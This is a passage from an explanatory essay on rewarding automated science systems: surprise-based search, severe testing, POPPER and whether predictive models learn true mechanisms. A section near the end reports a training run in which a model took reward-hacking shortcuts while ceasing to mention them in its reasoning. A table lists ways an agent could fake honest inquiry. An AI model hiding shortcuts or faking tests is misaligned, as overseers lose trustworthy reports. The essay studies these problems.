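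prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

The system then runs the test, shows the model the results and asks another n times. If k′ of these answers are "true", it adds them to the earlier ones:

posterior = Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + (n − k) + (n − k′))

Suppose 9 of 30 answers are "true" before the test and 27 of 30 afterwards. The average belief rises from 10/32, or 0.31, to 37/62, or 0.60. In the original version, a finding counted as surprising if the average crossed 0.5, as it does here.

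The system adds the two sets of answers by formula because a model does badly when it combines old belief and new evidence by itself. GPT-4o began with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. When Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its stated belief dropped to 0.51, about what it would be if the model had ignored its earlier belief. The formula gives 0.74. However, asking one model 30 times does not produce 30 separate pieces of evidence, and the size of the shift depends partly on how many times the system asks.

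Surprise also guides the search. AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on the results along its branch. To decide where to grow the tree, it gives each hypothesis H the score

(surprising findings in H's branch) / N(H) + C · √( 2 · log N(parent) / N(H) )

where N counts visits and C is a constant. The left-hand term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the right-hand term favours branches that the search has rarely visited. After each test the system updates the scores back to the root. In February 2026 the developers replaced the yes-or-no reward with the size of the shift in average belief. They also let the model answer "maybe" or decline to comment.

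Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It produced 5% to 29% more findings that counted as surprising to the model than other search methods did, although all the methods used the same reward. The advantage over greedy search disappeared when o4-mini, a reasoning model, replaced GPT-4o.

In a human study of more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprising findings also surprised the raters. The figure was between 11% and 21% when the search instead used the model's direct ratings of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. This suggests that measuring a shift in belief works much better than asking a model for such ratings. The paper calls the raters "domain experts", which is generous. They were recruited online, had a master's degree or doctorate in a technical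 field, and typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis.

### What students found

In spring 2026, ten student teams at the University of Washington spent several weeks checking AutoDiscovery's output on materials science data. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* reports mixed results. One team was building proteins that switch on under light, which requires inserting a light-sensitive segment in the right place. AutoDiscovery proposed that the working designs held the segment at a few strong points rather than many weak ones. This pattern matched every design the team had tested in the laboratory and a long-established principle of protein binding.

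Another team of students gave it 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations. About half of its hypotheses were illogical and none was worth pursuing, which the students blamed on the synthetic data. With real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads, and the students then had to work out which were physically plausible.

A team studying lithium batteries got the most intriguing lead, that diagnostic tests may wear batteries out. The evidence was a correlation, and batteries that have been in use for longer have probably had more tests as well as more wear, so only a controlled experiment could show whether testing does any harm.

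### How surprise misleads

Surprise depends on the system's prior beliefs. If those beliefs are wrong about something every oncologist knows, correcting them earns as much reward as a real discovery.

AutoDiscovery could even count a finding as surprising when earlier results had in effect already established it, because it asked the model about each hypothesis without mentioning those results. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. The number of surprises fell by about 37.5% on net, as 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared and new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared. People with relevant expertise judged that 13 of 44 surprising findings in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science were already predictable from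 earlier results.

Putting the corrected measure into the reward barely changed how many real surprises the search found. To find more, the team had to change how the system picked its next hypothesis. The new method skipped hypotheses that earlier results had already made either more believable or less believable, and preferred those unlike anything the system had tested. This raised the number of real surprises by about 31%.

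A confounded correlation can be very surprising too. In a breast cancer example from Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), the system found that patients with mutations in one gene, PIK3CA, had fewer mutations in another, TP53, than chance would predict. Its average belief in the pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The post suggests that the two mutations may do the same job, or that a cell with both may not survive. But *BeWith*, a paper on relationships between cancer mutations, notes that such a pattern can also arise when the two mutations belong to different subtypes of cancer. The belief would have shifted just as far in that case, because the test only checked whether the pattern was in the data. A system that tests 500 hypotheses and ranks them by surprise will also put some flukes at the top.

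A more basic weakness is that the formulas cover only the hypotheses the system has thought of. Suppose both hypotheses about the barometer are wrong, and storms come on 45% of the days when someone holds the needle at "low". After 200 such days with 90 storms, the odds would be about 300 to 1 in favour of the pressure hypothesis, which predicted 38 storms, because the needle hypothesis predicted 150 and did even worse. The system would have gained 0.97 of the 1 bit available and be almost certain of a false hypothesis.

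In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) tested a version of this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Each agent had to recover a hidden equation in which the output fell smoothly as one input rose, apart from a narrow peak covering 7% of that input's range. The starting measurements missed the peak. In each of 12 rounds, the agent proposed equations, saw which ones fitted best after a penalty for complexity, and chose two new measurements.

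The simple curves that fitted the early data nearly agreed across the gap where the peak lay, and differed mainly at one end of the range. GPT-6.1-Sol usually measured close to where its leading equations disagreed most. It measured inside the peak in only one of 32 trials and never recovered the equation. Sonnet 5.5 stayed less close to those points of disagreement, measured inside the peak in 19 trials and recovered the equation in 7. Measuring at random would have hit the peak in about 26 trials, and always measuring the middle of the widest gap hit it in all 32.

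The experiment does not isolate the strategy perfectly, because nobody told the agents to follow disagreement and both mostly chose whole numbers. Sonnet 5.5 found 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number and none of the other nine. Once it had measured at three or more points across a peak, it recovered the equation every time. The experiment is still a good reason to use part of any measurement budget where all the current hypotheses agree, especially early on.

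### Leads and conclusions

Defenders of surprise can accept most of this. They want to use surprise to pick leads for people to investigate, then test which leads are true.

The best example in favour of optimizing surprise is a finding about invasive lobular carcinoma, which makes up about 15% of breast cancer diagnoses in the United States. Doctors had long thought that these tumours provoke little immune response, but AutoDiscovery found more immune activity than expected in a heavily studied public dataset. Ai2 (2026) reports that the researchers saw the same pattern in a separate group of patients, then examined tumour samples and found T-cells, a type of immune cell, around the tumours. The researchers warned that this does not prove immunotherapy would work, according to GeekWire's *AI turns up a promising finding in cancer data*. An oncologist had given the system brief guidance at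 the start, and without human input it had found nothing new of clinical value.

Philosophers have a good argument for setting a lower bar at this stage. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, define how worthwhile it is to pursue an idea as

expected value of what scientists would learn − expected cost of finding out

An idea can therefore be worth pursuing even if it is probably false. If a lead has a 5% chance of being right, would be worth 100 units if it were, and takes resources worth 2 units to check, pursuing it yields a net gain of 3 units on average. AI tools can reduce the resources needed, but the same paper warns of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which the speed and ease of the tools make ideas seem more promising than they are.

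The defenders' reply is partly right, but it depends on somebody checking the leads. AutoDiscovery took about 75 seconds per hypothesis in its original tests, while a controlled experiment on batteries could take months. A laboratory that can check ten leads a year gains little from a list of 500 unless the best ones come first, so the ranking has to reflect more than the model's surprise.

### Who decides what is worth pursuing?

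Other systems try to predict which questions will matter. Some forecast which pairs of concepts that have not been studied together will appear together in future papers or be highly cited. Others learn to predict how interesting scientists will find an idea.

Khosrowi objects in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that a topic scientists are likely to study is not necessarily worth studying. A paper may combine two concepts because the idea is good, or because a well-funded group happens to work on both. A system trained on published research learns from both kinds of paper. Simply recommending ideas that scientists would otherwise miss does not solve the problem, since they may have good reason to ignore them.

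Khosrowi also argues that these systems change what they predict. If scientists follow a forecast that a topic will become popular, the forecast comes true whether or not the topic deserved the attention. Testing a system on past papers cannot reveal this effect, because its forecasts could not have influenced them. The system might speed up good work or open up new areas, but it might also steer scientists toward poor projects and away from good ones they would otherwise have found. The harm is hard to measure because nobody sees the research that would have happened without the system. Human committees have biases too, but Khosrowi replies that automation can spread one set of biases across a whole field.

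Surprise avoids part of this problem because its score does not depend on what is popular or well funded, but it still needs a separate standard of what is worth knowing. In AutoDiscovery's study, raters found the hypotheses that the system chose by surprise no more interesting or useful than those it chose by the other measures. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that "interesting" and "useful" are too vague to guide a search. The ratings could equally mean that how much a finding surprises a model has little to do with how much people want to know it.

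## The case for rewarding severe tests and honest inquiry

Surprise can pick out leads, but showing which of them are true requires trying hard to refute them. The fifth view holds that a finding is only as good as the process that produced it, and that an automated science system should therefore be rewarded for running tests that its claims could fail and for reporting how those tests came out.

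Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show why a finished result is not enough to judge a study by. They gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no such link. Both could make any choice that an epidemiologist might defend, such as which people to leave out. The first agent reported that depression scores fall by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no link.) The second found no link, with a p-value of 0.855. The estimates conflict less than the conclusions do, because the first agent's estimate lies inside the second's margin of error. But each report looks competent, and a reader who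 saw only one could not tell that the agent had been told what to conclude.

### Trying to refute a claim

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that scientists should try to refute their theories. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. A theory earns credit when its risky predictions survive testing. In 1919, for example, astronomers measured how far the sun bends passing starlight. Einstein's theory predicted about twice the bending that Newton's did, so the measurement could easily have refuted it.

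Popper contrasted this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority. Under this theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it does so to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who jumps in to save the child does so to prove that he dares to attempt a rescue. Simply Psychology's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper called such theories unscientific because no evidence could count against them, but he did not mean that they were false.

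Kuhn objected that scientists rarely give up a theory after one failed test, and they are often right not to. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to the predicted place. They later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet they called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and the error turned out to be in Newton's theory. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the theory, an instrument or an assumption about the number of planets.

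An investigator with only one theory is also likely to protect it. The geologist T. C. Chamberlin warned in 1890 that scientists grow fond of their explanations as parents do of their children. His remedy, the method of multiple working hypotheses, was to draw up every reasonable explanation at the start and develop them all. This also guards against stopping at one cause when there are several. Rivers, glaciers and movements of the Earth's crust had each been proposed as the origin of the Great Lakes basins, and Chamberlin thought all three had probably contributed.

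In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt turned this into a routine he called strong inference. Scientists list the alternative hypotheses, devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it cleanly, and repeat the cycle with the remaining hypotheses. Platt credited the rapid progress of molecular biology to this habit. He suggested asking any scientist with a theory which experiment could disprove it. The robot Adam studied yeast genes in much this way. But if every hypothesis on the list is false, the last one remaining is false too, a weakness that Cang's hidden peak exposed.

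### What makes a test severe

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has given the most precise account of a good test. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) and earlier work, Mayo says that a claim H passes a severe test with data x if two conditions hold:

1. x agrees with H.
2. If H were false, the test would very probably have produced a result that agrees with H less well than x does.

Suppose that half of a plant's seeds normally sprout, and a system is looking for an additive that raises the rate. It tries 20 additives on 100 seeds each, and counts an additive as effective if at least 60 seeds sprout. Additive 14 passes with 61. For a single useless additive, the chance of reaching 60 is only 2.84%. But if all 20 are useless, the chance that at least one passes is

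1 − (1 − 0.0284)²⁰ ≈ 0.44

so this procedure had a 44% chance of producing a "discovery" from nothing. The claim about additive 14 has passed a weak test.

The system now tests additive 14 alone on 100 new seeds, with the same pass mark. A useless additive would fail 97% of the time, while one that raised the rate to 70% would pass 99% of the time. If 52 seeds sprout, the claim has failed a severe test. This result is strong evidence against an increase to 70%, because an additive with that effect would almost certainly have passed.

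Some Bayesian statisticians reject this reasoning because they hold that 61 sprouted seeds are the same evidence about additive 14 however many other additives the system tried. By their reckoning, the result favours a 70% rate over a 50% rate by only about 1.8 to 1, which is too weak to persuade anyone even if the system had tried no other additives. That is a fair reply if the system publishes all 20 results. If it publishes only the best one, a Bayesian also has to allow for how the system chose it, so under either view the reader needs to know what else the system tried.

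*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that releasing code and results is now routine but does not show whether an experiment could have refuted the hypothesis. For example, an agent may change its method, dataset and a technical setting all at once, then credit the improvement to the method.

### Virtues as behaviour

Even a severe test needs someone who wants to run it and is willing to report the outcome. The philosopher Robert Pennock argues in *An Instinct for Truth* (2019) that science depends on the character of scientists, and that scientific virtues are the traits that help people discover truths about nature. He considers curiosity and honesty central, and also includes scepticism and humility before evidence. These are traits of an investigator, unlike simplicity and scope, which are features of a theory.

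An agent need not feel curious for this to be useful. What matters is whether its behaviour has the same effect on the research, and much of that behaviour leaves a record:

| Virtue | What a log of the agent's actions could show | How an agent could fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | It follows up an odd reading that the task did not mention | It runs unusual experiments and never uses the results |
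| Honesty | It reports every test, including those that went badly | It confesses to a few harmless failures |
| Scepticism | It looks for faults in a result that supports its hypothesis | It runs checks that could hardly fail |
| Humility before evidence | It changes its answer, or its confidence, after a failed prediction | It announces a change of mind and submits the same answer |

In the enzyme hunt, the agent that stopped to examine the repeats beside an unusual gene showed curiosity in this sense. It also showed some scepticism by searching for earlier papers before writing up the find.

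### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that also has testing built into it. A user gives it a hypothesis in plain words, for example that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. A design agent works out what the data should look like if the hypothesis were false, and plans a test of that. It sees only the names and descriptions of the columns in the available databases, so it cannot look for a promising result first and then choose a test to match. A language model then discards tests that have little to do with the hypothesis, and an execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.

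The difficulty is in combining several tests, because an agent that keeps going until something looks significant will eventually get lucky. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value:

e = κ · p^(κ − 1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1

If the relationship doesn't exist, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and e averages exactly 1. The e-value is therefore like the payout on a fair $1 bet that the relationship exists. POPPER multiplies the e-values together, which is like staking all the money from each bet on the next. It declares the hypothesis validated when the product E reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will tolerate. With α = 0.1, $1 must grow to $10. If every bet is fair, the chance of that ever happening is at most one in ten, no matter how many bets there are or when the system stops.

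In the ZAP70 example, κ = 0.5 reproduces the published figures:

| Round | Question | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity rise and fall with that of genes in the pathway, across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Do genetic variants that alter ZAP70 activity also alter the pathway? | Test failed to run | 0.5 | 1.3 |
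| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with changes in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The product passes 10 in the fourth round, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis. (The paper gives no e-value for the failed third round, but its final total fits only if that round cost half the stake.)

Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their data, which destroys any real relationship. With α = 0.1, POPPER validated 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the resulting false hypotheses on three benchmarks. It validated between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Nine computational biologists who did one of the benchmarks were similarly accurate but took almost ten times as long.

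The guarantee depends on the agents designing and running valid tests. When Huang and colleagues removed the relevance check, false positives on the interleukin-2 benchmark rose to 34%. When they replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, false positives rose to 78%. Misread p-values were the most common cause of failure.

Better models would not necessarily fix a deeper problem with how POPPER interprets its tests. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that there is no relationship, and it counts each refutation as evidence for the user's hypothesis. This is valid only if whatever the test looks for would be absent without regulation. In round 2 it could be present anyway, because T-cells have an active ZAP70 gene and also make interleukin-2, so tissues with more T-cells should show more of both whether or not one regulates the other. Shuffling the columns removes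 all correlations, including confounded ones, so the measured error rate covers flukes but is little guide to errors from confounding. Fa and Culjak make the related criticism that POPPER's experiments so far are all analyses of existing databases. They want agents to design physical experiments that could distinguish between the explanations, and argue that because agents have made analysis almost free, the old excuse for not trying to refute an analysis is gone.

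Another group adapted POPPER to test an agent's own current hypothesis, which is closer to what Popper had in mind. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, agents had to find the rate laws of simulated enzyme reactions. The tests raised the share of exactly correct laws from 64.2% to 75.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but lowered it from 87.7% to 70.4% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Perhaps some tests were faulty and led the agent to abandon correct laws.

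### What agents do without such a system

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary agents investigate. They ran three models, each with two kinds of supporting software, more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In some domains the agent mostly had to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while in others it had to work out something hidden, such as which metal ions were in a solution or how a set of resistors was wired. The best agents were close to perfect on the more closely guided procedures, but no agent reached 60% on the hardest versions of two of the tasks that involved working out something hidden.

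To study the agents' reasoning, the team sampled 626 traces, the written records of what an agent thought and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and linked related steps, such as a test to the evidence it produced. The researchers then searched these diagrams for patterns such as untested claims, which appear as hypotheses with no link to any test.

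| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gathered evidence and did not use it | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Agent made a claim and did not test it | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Agent revised a belief after contrary evidence | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Agent ran several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The top figure means that 68% of traces contained some unused evidence, not that agents ignored 68% of their evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall but had the highest rate, possibly because an agent that gathers more evidence has more chances to leave some of it unused. Unused evidence was also most common (82%) in the procedural domains, where it may do little harm. The figures for untested claims and independent tests are more worrying, because untested claims were more common (63%) in the domains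 where testing was needed. The 26% rate of revision may be less worrying than it looks, because some traces will have contained nothing to refute. The Neptune case also suggests that the ideal rate is below 100% even when something does go wrong.

A language model labelled the traces, which adds some doubt, particularly because it was one of the three models under study. Human experts agreed with 95.7% of the labels they checked, but they mostly judged whether those labels were correct, and a missing link is harder to notice than a wrong one. If the labelling model missed a link between some evidence and a later judgment, that evidence would count as ignored.

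### Newer models

All three models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on their successors. The closest results suggest that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery* examined 243 attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to find altered laws of physics. In 15.7% of them, the agent recognized that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In 25.1%, it made claims that its own data did not support. These faults are narrower than the ones Ríos-García and colleagues counted, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

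Cang's experiment with the hidden peak is more encouraging about Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 19 runs, a measurement fell at least ten times the noise level away from the smooth curve, and in 16 of those the agent's leading equation soon included a peak. When the signal was weaker, the leading equation gained a peak in only 2 of 13 runs. The setup helped, because a program refitted and ranked all the equations after every round, which made a bad fit hard to overlook.

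That kind of help may matter more than Ríos-García and colleagues suggest. In their study, the choice of supporting software accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability, and they concluded that software alone cannot repair the reasoning. But they compared only two general-purpose designs, neither of which made the agent keep track of its beliefs. The *Steering* system does this by keeping a tree of hypotheses, marking each observation as supporting or conflicting with each one, and having the model reassess its confidence after every experiment. Failures to revise fell from 15.7% to 9.5%. When the researchers removed the belief updates, exact accuracy on the enzyme reactions dropped from 79.0% to 67.9%, which is some evidence that better inquiry also produces better answers. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) similarly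 found that an agent told only to plan its work never stated a belief and then updated it, but did so when given a protocol that tied each change of belief to a piece of evidence.

### What happens when developers grade the reasoning

Ríos-García and colleagues want to go further and make reasoning itself a target of training. Developers would reward a model for traces in which it tests and revises its hypotheses. But a model can learn to write text that describes testing and revision without doing either.

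Google's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), covers a closely related problem. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. It looked at shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

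This was one small run, separate from any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence in Google's run. But shortcuts may have become more common in the comparison run too, so the pressure may not have caused the increase in Google's run. That pressure also discouraged talk of bad behaviour, whereas Ríos-García and colleagues propose rewarding good reasoning, but the incentive is much the same. Rewarding a model for traces containing the words "this contradicts my hypothesis" would encourage it to produce those words, and researchers who relied on the traces to catch careless inquiry would lose their best source of information.

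### Rewarding the tests themselves

Defenders of the process view can reply that developers should reward what an agent does and ignore how it describes its work. The software around the agent can record every experiment, so an agent that ran 20 tests cannot pass them off as one. A simulator can also calculate each test's value. Suppose an agent must decide whether a colourless solution contains silver or mercury(II) ions. Adding chloride deserves credit because it turns the silver solution cloudy and leaves the mercury one clear. Checking the colour again deserves none, however thorough the agent claims to be. In the seed example, if the reward equalled the probability that the procedure would have rejected a false claim, trying 20 additives and reporting the best would earn 0.56, and the fresh test of additive 14 would earn 0.97.

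This is harder to fake than a well-written trace, but an agent could still earn credit by severely testing claims that nobody doubts or by comparing its hypothesis with weak rivals. POPPER's results without the relevance check show how much damage irrelevant tests can do even when the statistics are sound. Outside a simulator, someone also has to estimate what would have happened if the claim were false, and that estimate may be wrong.

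An agent rewarded for running tests may still ignore the results. Researchers could check for this by copying the agent just before a result arrives and giving the copy the opposite result. If both versions submit the same conclusion with the same confidence, the result had no effect. But an agent trained on this check might learn to drop its hypothesis whenever a result looks bad. Astronomers following that rule would have abandoned Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Instead, they kept the theory, calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and found Neptune by looking there. A good reward would also give credit for keeping a hypothesis in this way, provided the agent goes on to test its new explanation.

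## Does accurate prediction bring the right mechanism with it?

Astronomers used Newton's theory to work out where to look for Neptune, which they could not have done with a curve fitted to Uranus's past positions, however well it predicted the next one. Defenders of prediction expect a system that keeps improving its forecasts to end up with something like Newton's theory. Forecast accuracy cannot distinguish between mechanisms that imply the same observations, so the open question is whether such a system finds the right mechanism when the data are enough to identify it. Testing this requires knowing the true mechanism, so most of the experiments use simulated worlds.

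### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated solar systems with up to ten planets and recorded each body's position at regular intervals. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million of these sequences to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

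The team tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way when the data allow several. The team trained the model a little further on a small new task and examined how it filled in the missing answers.

This is easiest to see in a simpler world from the same paper, where a walker moves along a line of five positions. Starting from position 1, the moves "right, right, left" lead to position 2, and so do the moves "right, stay". The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model on some labelled sequences, and asked it to label others. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that generalizes from the walker's position should give those two sequences the same label every time. For two sequences x and x′, the scores are

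respecting state = P(same answer | x and x′ end in the same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | x and x′ end in different positions)

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on this world always predicted a legal next move, but scored only 0.48 and 0.68.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After the extra training, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

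Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = G·m₁·m₂/r². They used symbolic regression to find an equation for the model's force predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different false laws. In one sample the predicted force varied as cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), in another as sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five equations did not include distance. When the team gave a simple learner the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law in every sample.

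Symbolic regression always returns some equation, so the five laws are better evidence that the model's force predictions followed no simple rule than that the model had learned five rules. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a sun, which could have made the task unfair. To allow for this, the team included two true forces from each test system in the training data, so that only the distance was left to vary. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits do reveal those masses. Its force predictions gave another false law, F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

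The board game Othello suggests how a model can predict well and still lose track of the state. Two different boards can allow the same legal moves, so a model can treat them alike without making its next prediction worse. Training on 20 million games lowered a transformer's score for distinguishing boards from 0.84 to 0.62. Another type of network, trained to reconstruct the board, often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves. However, other researchers have recovered much of the board from similar models' internal activity. A model may therefore contain much of the state without using it when it learns something new.

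### What a short memory changed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain and fix the failure on orbits. The original model divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code, so at first the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When the researchers used a linear formula to read coordinates from the trained model's codes, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without reliable positions, a model will struggle to work out a planet's distance from the sun.

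Replacing the bins with ordinary numbers let small errors build up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the model much better at recovering from its own errors.

The model still did not represent forces accurately until they shortened its memory. Under Newton's laws, the next position depends on only the last two:

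r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)·Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path through the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A model given two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force, but a model given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

Liu and colleagues tested how well a linear formula could read each quantity from the model's internal activity:

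| Positions in memory | R² for force | R² for the ellipse's shape | Error in predicting the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Lower |

This result considerably strengthens the case for prediction. The short-memory model learned only to predict positions, without being given any forces or a law of gravity, and its constraints were general enough to suit many physical systems. The earlier failure therefore does not show that prediction can never lead a transformer to Newtonian forces.

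But the model that fitted ellipses made better predictions, so a developer choosing between the two by predictive error would have kept it. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws need no more, and a researcher in an unfamiliar field would not know this. An ellipse also correctly describes a lone planet's orbit. Its weakness would show only if something changed, for example if a collision knocked the planet onto a new path and made the old positions misleading. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based model to cope better with unfamiliar conditions, but they present this as speculation.

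Their simulation was also easier than the original because it had one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on position. Finding a force inside a model is a weaker result than showing that the model generalizes from it, which the inductive bias probe tests.

### Agents that can experiment

The orbit models had only observations to learn from, but *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents that could intervene. Each agent worked with imaginary crystals whose properties, such as temperature, radiation and resonance frequency, obeyed hidden equations. The agent was given some earlier measurements, could change properties of one crystal, and had to predict the frequency of a second crystal that obeyed the same equations. It also had to draw arrows between properties to show which ones directly affected which others.

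The researchers scored the arrows with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × (correct arrows) / (arrows claimed + arrows that exist)

If a system has eight arrows and an agent claims nine, four of them correct, F1 is 0.47. If the agent claims seven, six of them correct, F1 is 0.80.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time on systems with six variables from observations alone, but its F1 was only 0.471. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its F1 rose to 0.80. Each condition had at most 50 systems, so the drop in accuracy amounts to at most six answers and may be chance, but the rise in F1 is less likely to be.

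Some of the gap comes from the task itself. The agent could see all the second crystal's other properties, so it needed only the equation for frequency. How those other properties affected one another made no difference to the prediction. An agent could learn exactly what the prediction required and still get a poor F1, so accurate prediction is weak evidence that the rest of its causal diagram is correct.

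Better data did not always help models find the mechanism. Yang and colleagues gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of letting it choose its own. On four-variable systems its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its F1 fell. The model seems to have used the interventions mainly as extra points for fitting the frequency equation. Curved relationships caused a different failure, in which accuracy fell from 48% to 24% even though the agent recovered the arrows at least as well as before. The agent had found plausible causes but misestimated the size of their effects.

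Many agents also stopped too early, typically leaving about half their interventions unused. Failed runs tended to end with hypotheses that contradicted the agent's own measurements. When the researchers made GPT-5-mini check its final hypothesis against its data, its accuracy on systems with four variables rose from 48% to 60%. That is a modest gain, about 30 systems out of 50 instead of 24, but the check takes very little effort.

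OpenAI has since replaced both models, and current ones would probably do better. The systems had only three to seven variables and mostly straight-line relationships. Interventions shifted a property's baseline without cutting off its other causes, so they were less informative than setting the property outright.

### The right law with the wrong forecast

An agent can also find the right law and still forecast badly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) introduces Synthetic Universes, a benchmark that pairs familiar physical laws with slightly altered versions. The agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report the law behind them. A program then used the reported law to predict how the same motion would continue and how motion would proceed from a new starting point. A separate check compared the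 reported law with the true one.

| World | Familiar law | Altered law | Predicted well | Recovered the altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Force ∝ 1/r² | Force ∝ 1/r^2.3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | Force ∝ v | Force ∝ v^1.6 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | Force ∝ x | Force ∝ x^1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Force ∝ sin θ | Force ∝ sin θ · (1 + 0.4θ), for positive θ | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
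| Two other worlds | Still under review | Still under review | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | | | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Only two of the 20 trials did both. Six predicted well with the wrong law, and three found the right law but predicted badly.

Errors affect predictions differently for drag and gravity. A moving object slows down under any of the candidate drag laws, so different laws can predict nearly the same path. In an orbit, a small error in a coefficient makes the predicted planet run slightly fast or slow, and after several circuits it may be on the wrong side of the sun. But altered gravity also changes the orbit in an obvious way. The planet's closest approach to the sun stays in the same place under an inverse-square law, but if the exponent is 2.3, the closest approach of a nearly circular orbit moves round by about 70° each time. One agent noticed this rotation, rejected an exponent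 of 2 and estimated 2.30.

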